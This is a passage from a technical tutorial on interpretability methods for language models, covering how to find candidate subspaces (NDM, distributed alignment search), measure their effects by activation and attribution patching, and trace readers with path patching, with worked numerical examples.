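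To apply this to GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn collected states from ordinary text and divided the 768 dimensions into 24 blocks of 32. An orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates each state before the division. For every state $n$ and block $s$, the method finds the nearest other state within that block, $n^*$, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\| \hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)} \right\|$$

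where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated state in block $s$. Because a rotation preserves the distance between whole states, $R$ cannot lower this loss by simply shrinking everything.

After an initial period of training, the method regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks, a measure of how much information one gives about the other. It divides the estimate by the pair's combined dimension and merges pairs that exceed a threshold. Training then continues with the larger blocks and stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. In the version Huang and Hahn preferred, four layers of GPT-2 small had 11 to 13 subspaces each at the end of training.

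The loss also has an interpretation in information theory. The dependence among all the subspaces together, called total correlation, is

$$C = \sum_s H(X_s) - H(X_1,\dots,X_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $X_s$ is the content of subspace $s$. Rotation does not change the joint entropy in the last term. Smaller distances between neighbours indicate lower entropy within each subspace, so reducing them should reduce $C$ and make the subspaces more independent. The argument is heuristic, because the standard estimate of entropy uses the logarithm of the distance and NDM uses the distance itself. In a toy model with 40 features in two groups, the method recovered two six-dimensional subspaces with one group in each. With more groups and dimensions it sometimes settled on an imperfect division.

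NDM has its own assumptions. It tends to merge variables that are correlated in the training text, and Huang and Hahn expected this for a city's country and continent. A variable that needs only one or two dimensions must share its block with something else, since no block is smaller than 32 dimensions. The number of subspaces also depends on the settings. Across the 24 combinations Huang and Hahn tried, NDM divided the same four layers into anywhere from 5 to 19 subspaces.

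### Candidates trained on the output

Other methods use the patching effect to find a subspace. Tang and colleagues trained a mask over principal components, in which a value between 0 and 1 sets how much of each component to patch. The loss rewards a higher logit for a chosen answer and penalises the sum of the mask's values, so training keeps only components that raise that logit enough to offset the penalty. The method assumes that the relevant information lines up with a modest number of principal components, since the mask would have to keep 50 components to capture a single direction that blends all 50.

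Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes this restriction by learning the directions as well. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the kind of hypothesis that an interchange intervention tests. Suppose that one internal variable holds the position of the repeated name. Two prompts both end "John gave a drink to" and differ only in the order of the first two names, so "Mary" is the correct answer to both. Copying the variable from the prompt beginning "When John and Mary" into a run on the one beginning "When Mary and John" should make the model give the counterfactual answer, "John".

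The search then repeats four steps over many prompt pairs:

1. Multiply the clean and corrupted states by an orthogonal matrix $R$. The first $k$ coordinates of the rotated state are the candidate subspace, and the first $k$ rows of $R$ are the columns of $P$.
2. Replace those $k$ coordinates in the clean state with the corrupted ones, rotate back and run the remaining layers. This is an ordinary subspace patch.
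3. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the patched model gives the counterfactual answer $y^*$ a high probability.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

In symbols, DAS minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln p\left(y^* \mid h_{\text{clean}} + PP^\top\Delta\right)$$

The researcher chooses the dimension $k$ beforehand. Geiger and colleagues compared several values by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the counterfactual answer. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, accuracy at the first layer rose from 0.88 with one dimension per variable to 1.00 with eight. But at layer 11 of BERT, an older language model, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.86 when the dimension rose from 128 to 256. *Emergent Symbol-like Number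 Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes separate training runs for different dimensions, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version of DAS that instead learns the dimension through a mask.

Perfect accuracy does not guarantee that the hypothesis describes what the subspace contains. At layer 9 of BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation split it into two parts that encoded the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The same test on the equality network scored about 0.5, no better than chance, so there the subspace did seem to hold the relation itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can also find directions that affect the output only when patching activates a dormant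 pathway.

### Partitions, overlaps and dimensions

The methods return sets of candidates with different structures:

| Method | Information used | Candidates | Training uses the patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rotation | None | Partition | No |
| PCA | States | Partition | No |
| Difference of means, probe | States and labels | One or a few directions | No |
| SAE clusters | States and an autoencoder | Partition | No |
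| Singular vectors | Weights | Directions that overlap between heads | No |
| NDM | States | Partition | No |
| Mask over principal components | Prompt pairs and an answer | One subspace per answer | Yes |
| DAS | Prompt pairs and a hypothesis | One subspace per variable, plus the rest | Yes |

If the candidates partition the state into perpendicular subspaces, each effect can count as a share of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state, to first order. Higher-order terms matter when the patch is large. Overlapping candidates count some of the effect twice. Suppose the difference vector and the model's sensitivity both lie along one direction. A second direction 30 degrees away will have 75% of the first one's effect, because $\cos^2 30^\circ = 0.75$, even though the model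 makes no separate use of it. The two would rank first and second while measuring the same thing. A partition avoids this but can split a variable between two subspaces, so that neither ranks as high as the whole variable would.

DAS can produce a partition too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with one subspace for each hypothesised variable and an extra one for activity that should not affect the behaviour. The extra subspace may be far larger than the others. Patching it tests whether the hypothesis has left out something that affects the behaviour.

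Raw effects are harder to compare when subspaces differ in dimension. The subspaces that NDM found after layer 4 of GPT-2 small have between 32 and 128 dimensions, and a larger subspace will usually contain more of the difference vector. Enlarging a subspace can still lower its effect if the added directions counteract the change. Huang and Hahn gave their random, coordinate and PCA baselines the same dimensions as the NDM subspaces, which makes whole partitions comparable but does not correct for size differences between subspaces within a partition.

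### Choosing and scoring by the same effect

If a DAS subspace outranks the principal components at the same site, the result is partly circular, because DAS, unlike PCA, is trained to find a subspace that changes the answer when patched. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore classify methods by how their training treats the effect of patching. PCA, probes and differences of means don't use the effect. With a squared-error loss, the target can be a chosen effect, such as the total effect $T$. A cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the answer has changed, which is one reason why patching a DAS subspace often has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

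The circularity is only partial because the search can use only effects the model can produce. How much it can find depends on how many subspaces it can choose from. A $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional stream has $k(d-k)$ adjustable parameters, so in GPT-2 small a single direction has 767 and a 64-dimensional subspace has 45,056. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. The search could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than the 16-dimensional input, even though these networks had never learned the variable. Running the same search on an untrained copy of a model therefore gives a useful baseline for a trained subspace.

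A method's settings can also introduce circularity. NDM never uses patching effects in training, but Huang and Hahn chose among 24 combinations of settings using the same patching tests whose results they reported. The combinations scored from 0.52 to 0.71 on how strongly the effects concentrate in a few subspaces. Even the lowest score beat the better PCA baseline, which scored 0.38, so the choice of settings cannot explain NDM's lead over PCA, though it does inflate the reported margin.

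Testing a chosen subspace on held-out prompts corrects for luck in the selection. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 directions with no true effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.32, but the same direction should average zero on new prompts. The accuracies that Geiger and colleagues report for DAS are from the best of three runs on the training data, so some of this luck may remain in them. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* instead evaluates the learned subspaces on held-out pairs.

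Testing on new prompts does not correct for what the training rewards. If a direction has a large effect because of how the model responds to patches along it, the effect will carry over to similar prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz scored their subspaces on pairs not used in training, and cross-entropy DAS still often scored higher than the whole-state patch. Held-out prompts from the same template also repeat its confounds, such as a name that always changes together with its position.

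A stricter check is to choose a subspace by one effect and score it by another. Tang and colleagues trained one mask to transfer the object that the opening description placed in a box, and another to transfer an object that a later sentence put there. Each mask recovered the other mask's answer about as well as its own, so neither was specific to the answer used in its training. But both were trained to raise the logit of an object, so the check does not remove the advantage they would have over principal components chosen without regard to the output.

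## Patching one subspace and estimating many

With prompt pairs, an output measure and candidate subspaces chosen, a researcher can measure each subspace's raw effect directly:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt. Store both states at the chosen layer and position, along with the clean output $M_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Subtract the clean state from the corrupted state to get the difference vector $\Delta$.
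3. Run the clean prompt again. At the chosen site, replace $h_{\text{clean}}$ with $h_{\text{clean}} + PP^\top\Delta$.
4. Recompute everything downstream of the site and read the output $M_{\text{patched}}$.
5. Record the raw effect, $M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{patched}}$.
6. Repeat for every prompt pair and average.

The results of the first two steps can be reused for every subspace, so only the patched run has to be repeated. The effect for each pair is worth recording along with the average, because a component can matter a great deal on a few prompts and still have a small average effect. For example, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study of fast approximations to patching, reports a few components that responded only to one particular name in the indirect-object task.

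The formula in step 3 gives the same result as the procedure in DAS, which rotates the state, swaps a block of coordinates and rotates back. Let $Q$ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span everything outside the subspace. The rotation $R = [P\;\,Q]^\top$ turns a state $h$ into two blocks, $P^\top h$ and $Q^\top h$. Taking the first block from the corrupted run and the second from the clean run, then rotating back, gives

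$$PP^\top h_{\text{corrupted}} + QQ^\top h_{\text{clean}} = h_{\text{clean}} + PP^\top\Delta$$

because $PP^\top + QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. The result depends only on $PP^\top$, so any other set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace gives the same patch.

### A three-coordinate example

Suppose a state has three coordinates and the output is the first plus the second minus half the third. The clean state is (2, 1, 0) and the corrupted state is (0, 1, 2), so the clean output is 3, the corrupted output is 0 and the total effect $T$ is 3. Patching one coordinate at a time gives:

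| Patched coordinate | Patched state | Output | Raw effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Second | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (2, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

The raw effects add up to $T$, but they need not in a real model, because its later layers are not linear. The second coordinate scores zero because both prompts give it the value 1, even though the output depends on it as strongly as on the first. If the corrupted state were (2, −1, 0) instead, the second coordinate would have a raw effect of 2 and the other two would score zero.

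The ranking also depends on how the researcher divides the space. Rotating the first and third coordinates by 45 degrees gives the new directions $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt2$. In these coordinates, the clean state is $(\sqrt2, 1, \sqrt2)$ and the corrupted state is $(\sqrt2, 1, -\sqrt2)$. The two states differ only in the last coordinate, so swapping it alone produces the whole corrupted state. The raw effects are 0, 0 and 3, compared with 2, 0 and 1 in the original coordinates.

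### One gradient for every subspace

A gradient can approximate the raw effects without a separate patched run for each subspace, layer, position and prompt pair. Let $E(h) = M_{\text{clean}} - M(h)$ be the raw effect of replacing the clean state with $h$, and let $w$ be the gradient of $E$ at the clean state. Since $E(h_{\text{clean}}) = 0$, a small change $v$ has an effect of about $w^\top v$. A subspace patch makes the change $v = PP^\top\Delta$, so

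$$\text{raw effect} \approx w^\top PP^\top\Delta$$

For a single direction $d$, the estimate is $(d^\top\Delta)(w^\top d)$. The first factor is how far the state moves along $d$ between the two prompts, and the second is how sensitive the output is to movement along $d$. For a larger subspace, the estimate is the sum of these products over its directions. In the example, $\Delta$ is (−2, 0, 2) and $w$ is (−1, −1, 0.5), so the products are 2, 0 and 1. They match the exact effects because the output is linear. Software usually returns the gradient of $M$, which must be negated to get $w$.

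The gradient $w$ does not depend on $P$, so a researcher can compute it once and use it for every subspace. To estimate each block's effect in a partition given by a rotation $R$, the researcher multiplies $Rw$ by $R\Delta$ coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products within that block. One backward pass also gives the gradient at every layer and position.

This is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* for components such as attention heads. Each prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda estimated that scoring every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would be about 30,000 times faster this way than patching them one by one. The speedup can matter just as much for subspaces. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each of which can write along 64 singular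 directions, giving 9,216 candidates. Patching each one at a single position for 500 prompt pairs would take 4.6 million forward passes, whereas the gradient method needs the equivalent of about 2,000. Nanda patched clean values into the corrupted run, so the gradient came from that run. Noising patches corrupted values into the clean run, so the gradient has to come from the clean run instead.

### One position or all of them

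A patch at one position leaves the other positions clean, so later layers read a mixture of the two prompts. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that models can combine the two coherently. They used prompts that give some context, such as a story, and then ask for one item from it, and they patched the whole state at the last position. Suppose the patched prompt tells a story set in Paris and asks for a character's name, while the other prompt asks for the city in a different story. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, and patches after layer 27 mostly produced the other prompt's answer. Around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the other prompt's question using the patched prompt's story, which gives "Paris" here. A similar pattern appeared in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. A logit difference between the two original answers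 would miss this third answer.

Replacing the whole state at every position of a layer leaves later layers with nothing from the clean prompt, so the raw effect is exactly $T$, which gives another check on the code. Replacing it at only some positions can give an effect smaller or larger than $T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced the whole state at two words of a movie review in Pythia-410m, the effect at layers 14 and 15 was about 120% of $T$.

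When the relevant position is unknown, a researcher can patch the same subspace at every position in one run. Huang and Hahn did this with prompts that make a false statement about a person, such as that Max Planck's Nobel Prize was in Literature, and later repeat it without the last word. Qwen2.5-1.5B can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training, and it copied about 60% of the time. They corrupted the prompts in two ways. The first replaced both mentions of the person with an invented name, which left nothing to recall. The second replaced only the first mention, which broke the link to the false statement. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from the first corruption made the model copy every time, while patching it from the second did not change how often the model recalled the fact. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying. Huang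 and Hahn patched all positions because they did not know the circuit and their partition was the same at every position.

The gradient estimate for such a patch is a sum over positions $t$:

$$\text{raw effect} \approx \sum_t w_t^\top PP^\top\Delta_t$$

The individual terms suggest where the effect arises. They are also worth inspecting when the total is small, because effects with opposite signs at two positions can cancel.

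### Where the gradient misleads

The estimate assumes that the output responds to the whole patch at the same rate as it responds to a tiny one. The first term it leaves out is

$$\tfrac12\, v^\top H v, \qquad v = PP^\top\Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $E$, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Halving the length of $v$ halves the estimated effect but divides this error by four, so the approximation should work better for small changes.

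That fits Nanda's results on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP and for whole residual-stream states. Patching a small subspace usually changes the state less than patching the whole state, so its effect should be easier to estimate. A subspace chosen because it contains most of $\Delta$ does not have this advantage.

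The gradient estimate for even a small patch can be badly wrong if the patch pushes a later component out of a region where its output barely responds to its input. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to one token, and a patch lowers that token's attention score by 6. The weight falls to about 20%, a drop of 79 percentage points. But at 99% the weight hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 6 points. Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives in Pythia-12B, especially among queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

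A second kind of false negative comes from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 indirectly, through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In one test with Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

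Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. Neither correction transfers perfectly to ranking subspaces. The first applies to queries and keys, which feed directly into one head's attention weights, but a residual-stream subspace can affect the attention of every head in every later layer. The second works with any subspace, because each blocked backward pass gives another gradient $w$, but it takes absolute values, which discards the sign that separates helpful subspaces from harmful ones. Its benefit also shrank when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts.

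### Normalisation layers

Layer normalisation rescales the state before each attention or MLP layer reads it. An exact patch accounts for this because the model recomputes the scale from the patched state. The rescaling also lets a patch affect layers that do not read the patched subspace, because if the patch increases the state's norm, normalisation shrinks every other component.

A gradient estimate can miss a patch's effect when the state is normalised. Suppose the clean state is (1, 0), the corrupted state is (0, 1), and the output is the first coordinate after rescaling the state to length one. Patching the whole state lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at the clean state is zero, because moving along the first coordinate changes only the length, which normalisation removes, and moving along the second has no first-order effect on the output. The estimated drop is therefore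 0 instead of 1. Nanda suggested treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient, which gives exactly 1 here because the two states have the same length. If a patch changes the length considerably, this estimate is wrong too.

Another remedy is to compute the gradient halfway between the clean and corrupted states, which gives 1.41 in this example. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this removes the second-order error for a whole-state patch, though generally not for a subspace patch. Each site needs its own forward and backward pass from the midpoint, but that one gradient can still be used to score every subspace there. At the last layer and position, where little computation remains beyond the final normalisation, the whole-state estimate differed from $T$ by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. The approximation was less reliable inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz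 mapped about 18,000 sites in six small models, and at 4,894 of them a direction trained with DAS had a larger exact effect than the first-order theory predicted for any direction. Most of the discrepancy came from changes in attention.

Normalisation is probably not the main source of error there either. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the scale in each normalisation layer with a constant. They then compared gradient estimates with exact residual-stream patches on 480 indirect-object prompts. Removing normalisation from GPT-2 small did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement over a model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other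 nonlinear parts of the model, so freezing the scale alone is unlikely to be enough.

### How closely estimates track exact effects

Gradient estimates match exact effects much more closely in some models and tasks than in others. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the two in 14 combinations of model and task, mainly for attention heads. For the five components with the largest exact effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the combination. It was 18% for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task.

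The gradient can rank effects more accurately than it estimates their sizes. Zhang and Wang measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The values ran from 0.35 for Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, which means that the gradient put about 68% and 86% of pairs in the right order. Gemma had the best ranking, but its error in effect size on the same task was 52%. Individual heads can also be ranked far from their correct position. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate, because the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

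Gradient estimates for whole layers can be excellent or useless. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with exact effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, a value not significantly different from zero. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work with another.

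Zhang and Wang also tested a correction that adds the second-order term. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error from 18% to 3% for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, but only from 53% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual recall. The term $v^\top Hv$ depends on the subspace, so ranking subspaces with this correction requires a forward pass and two backward passes for each one, whereas an exact patch needs just one forward pass and has no approximation error.

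### When to patch exactly

Estimation has little advantage over ordinary patching when the partition is small. Huang and Hahn's method divided each of four layers of GPT-2 small into 11 to 13 subspaces, so patching all of them at one site takes at most 13 runs per prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues likewise suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, where they were less confident in gradient-based estimates.

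When there are thousands of candidate subspaces, the gradient is best used to choose which ones to patch. Before relying on it, a researcher can compare $w^\top\Delta$, the estimate for the whole state, with the exact effect of a whole-state patch at the same site. This takes one extra run per pair. A large discrepancy shows that the output does not respond linearly to the change in state, so the subspace estimates may be wrong too. Close agreement does not guarantee that the subspace estimates are right, because errors can cancel.

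The researcher then patches the highest-ranked candidates exactly, ranking by absolute value so that harmful subspaces are included. Patching the top 100 of the 9,216 directions above on 500 pairs takes 50,000 forward passes instead of 4.6 million. This exposes false positives, but not subspaces that the gradient wrongly ranked low. Patching a random sample of the rest gives some protection. If none of 60 sampled candidates has an effect above a chosen threshold, the researcher can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the remainder do, though that could still leave over 400 important directions undiscovered. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of components and compare the average effect of groups that include a given component with that of groups that do not. This gives an upper bound on the effects of all the components left out, provided that effects within a group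 roughly add up.

Exact measurements can also correct the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the error in a component's estimate tends to recur across prompts for the same task. They measured the error on some prompts and added its average to the estimates for the others. For example, if a subspace's estimates average 0.8 over 500 pairs, and its exact effect exceeds the estimate by an average of 0.3 on 25 randomly chosen pairs, the corrected average is 1.1. For attention heads in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this correction reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79%. Averaging only the exact measurements gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as those of the corrected estimates.

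Zhang and colleagues warn that the correction can increase the error unless the prompts used for it are representative. They also project that it takes up to a few thousand prompts for the compute saved to match the compute used by the exact measurements. With a few hundred pairs, it is simpler to run exact patching on every pair for the leading candidates and for those close to any cutoff, where even a small error can change which subspaces make the list.

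## Using path patching to find what reads a subspace

Exact patching gives each subspace a raw effect that combines every route from the patched site to the output. In GPT-2 small, a state entering the last three layers feeds 36 attention heads, three MLPs and the final normalisation layer. A patch changes the input to all of them, and each change then spreads to later layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) explain in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that an ordinary patch therefore cannot show whether a component influenced the logits directly or through a later component.

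The direct effect of a patch is the part that travels along the residual stream to the logits without passing through any later component. The indirect effect is the part that passes through at least one later head or MLP. Together they make up the raw effect of an ordinary patch, which many papers call the component's total effect. This total effect differs from $T$, the effect of replacing the whole prompt.

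A subspace with a small raw effect may still strongly affect individual heads, because opposing effects along different routes can cancel. Path patching measures each route separately by letting the change in the subspace reach one head at a time.

### Four runs for one path

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to trace links between attention heads. It needs a sender, the head whose output changes, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. A head's values are the vectors it copies from the positions it attends to. The method takes four runs:

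1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Do the same with the clean prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold every other head at its clean output, but recompute the MLPs and normalisation layers. Record the value that this run would give the receiver.
4. Run the clean prompt once more and change only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and read the output.

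Freezing the heads in the third run blocks every route that goes from the sender through another head to the receiver. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect in this method is one that passes through no other head. Nothing is frozen in the fourth run, so the receiver's change can reach the logits by any route.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs at each step. With the final state as receiver, they found the Name Mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero) and the Negative Name Mover heads 10.7 and 11.10. With the Name Movers' queries as receiver, they found two S-Inhibition heads in layer 7 (7.3 and 7.9) and two in layer 8 (8.6 and 8.10). With the S-Inhibition heads' values as receiver, they found the Duplicate Token and Induction heads.

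Merullo and colleagues repeated the procedure on the larger GPT-2 Medium, which has one negative mover head that attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. The heads that most affected its queries were mostly different from those that affected the ordinary mover heads at the same position. The two kinds of mover head may therefore read different subspaces of the same state, which patching the whole state could not reveal.

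### Separate copies for separate paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

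The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path, so the rewritten network has four inputs:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four are equal, the output is the same as before. To patch only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$, a researcher gives $x_3$ the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean.

For example, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 12.

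| Corrupted copies | Paths changed | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $f_0$ to output | 10 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | $f_0$ to $f_1$ to output | 4 | 8 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | All paths through $f_0$ | 2 | 10 |
| $x_2$ | Input to $f_1$ to output | 7 | 5 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | All paths into $f_1$ | 3 | 9 |

The third row is an ordinary patch of $f_0$. Its effect of 10 is the sum of the direct effect, 2, and the indirect effect, 8, because the two routes meet only in the final sum. The two paths into $f_1$ have effects of 8 and 5 but a joint effect of 9, because they meet before the squaring. Path effects therefore do not generally add up to the raw effect.

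Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the rewritten network to test hypotheses about which paths matter. They feed the corrupted input to every path that should not matter under the hypothesis and measure how much the output changes. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. The paths in that account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths for longer repeated sequences and for a general tendency to repeat words raised this to 73.5%.

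### Sending a subspace to one reader

The rewriting also works for subspaces. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that any activation can be split into its projection onto a subspace and the remainder, and each part can have its own paths. For a residual-stream subspace, the sender is the component $PP^\top h$ at the chosen site, and the change to send is $PP^\top\Delta$.

To measure what one head's queries read, the researcher recomputes them as

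$$q = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h_{\text{clean}} + PP^\top\Delta\big)$$

where $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix, $\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation and $h_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean state that reaches this head. The head's keys and values, and all other readers, use the clean state. The formula holds even if the head is several layers after the site. Each layer in between adds its clean output to the stream, so the change arrives intact. Keeping routes through the intermediate MLPs open requires an extra run, as in the third step above, because their outputs change too.

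The same substitution in the key or value input tests those routes. To find the direct effect, the researcher adds $PP^\top\Delta$ to the final state and computes the logits:

$$\text{direct effect} = M(h_{\text{final}}) - M\big(h_{\text{final}} + PP^\top\Delta\big)$$

A subspace can directly affect the next-token logits only if the patched site is at the last position, because those logits depend only on the final residual state at that position. A subspace at an earlier position can affect them only through the keys and values of attention heads in later layers.

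A good check on the code is to add $PP^\top\Delta$ to every reader's input in one run, with nothing frozen. The result must exactly match the raw effect of the ordinary patch.

Path patching requires one more precaution in many recent models because several heads share the same keys. In the model that *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines, each set of keys serves four heads, so editing the stored keys would affect all four. The study instead recomputes one head's attention scores with the replacement keys and leaves the other three heads unchanged. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) similarly restricts a patch by position. It replaces one input token's keys and values only for the positions that produce the answer, while all other positions still read the originals.

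### From a position signal to the Name Movers

In the indirect-object circuit, the expected reader is known. Makelov and colleagues looked at the last token's state after layer 8, between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, for a single direction that carries the position of the repeated name. They took the gradient of the difference between the Name Movers' attention scores for the two names, which gives the direction that shifts their attention most per unit of change.

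Their paired prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. An ordinary patch along this direction lowered the logit difference by an average of 111.5% of its clean value, or about 3.9 given a clean average of about 3.5. The model preferred the wrong name in 45% of patched runs.

To find out how much of this effect passes through the Name Movers, a researcher can take the following steps:

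1. Store the states after layer 8 at the last token for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and for the version beginning "When John and Mary".
2. Compute $PP^\top\Delta$, where $P$ is the single unit vector $d$, so the change is $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$.
3. In a clean run, add this change to the query inputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token, and nowhere else.
4. Record the logit difference and the three heads' attention to each name.
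5. Repeat with the queries of the Negative Name Movers, then with other readers and the final state.

If the circuit is right, the third step should move attention from "Mary" to the first "John" and lower the logit difference. A large effect here is weak evidence on its own, because Makelov and colleagues derived the direction from these heads' attention scores. Effects through the other readers are more informative. The Negative Name Movers also attend to names but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. If they read the same signal, the effect through them will have the opposite sign, and the effect through the Name Movers alone could exceed 3.9. The direct effect should be close to zero, since "first" or "second" favours neither name until a head has looked up which name is in that position.

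Existing experiments support the main route. When Wang and colleagues path-patched all four S-Inhibition heads into the Name Movers' queries, attention moved from the right name to the first mention of the repeated one. When they used an ordinary patch to reverse only the position signal in the S-Inhibition heads' output, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues set the output of one S-Inhibition head to different points along a single direction taken from its weights. Moving one way shifted Name Mover 9.9's attention away from the first name, and moving the other way shifted it away from the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. Patching such directions lowered the logit difference by 97.5% of its clean value.

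### When direct effects and raw effects disagree

This position direction would rank near the top by raw effect but near the bottom by direct effect. The S-Inhibition heads show the same contrast. Reversing both the position and identity signals in their output changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, but these heads did not stand out when Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head to the final state.

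*reward-lens* compares the two kinds of ranking in reward models, which score an answer instead of predicting the next word. The score is the final state multiplied by a fixed vector, plus a constant. Multiplying a component's output by the same vector gives the component's contribution to the score, which approximates its direct effect. The study ranked 64 components, the attention and MLP parts of 32 layers, once by this contribution and once by the raw effect of an ordinary patch.

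For helpfulness in the Skywork model, the MLPs of layers 31, 30 and 29 had the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of score. The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 had the largest raw effects, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the attention part of layer 0 was third, at 6.09. Patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.445, so components that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

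The evidence is limited because each comparison used only one preference pair, a preferred answer and a worse one. The study tested three pairs for each of two models, but used about 695 pairs per model elsewhere. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125.

The study attributes the disagreement to redundancy, with other components compensating when a late MLP changes. Redundancy cannot explain layer 31, because no later layer exists to compensate for a change in its MLP. Its direct and raw effects should therefore match, apart from the final normalisation. One possible cause is that a component contributes a large amount to both answers, so swapping its output changes little. Another is that the software copies states only up to the length of the shorter text. If the patched answer is the longer one, its last token, where the score is measured, receives no patch, so patching the last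 MLP cannot have any effect.

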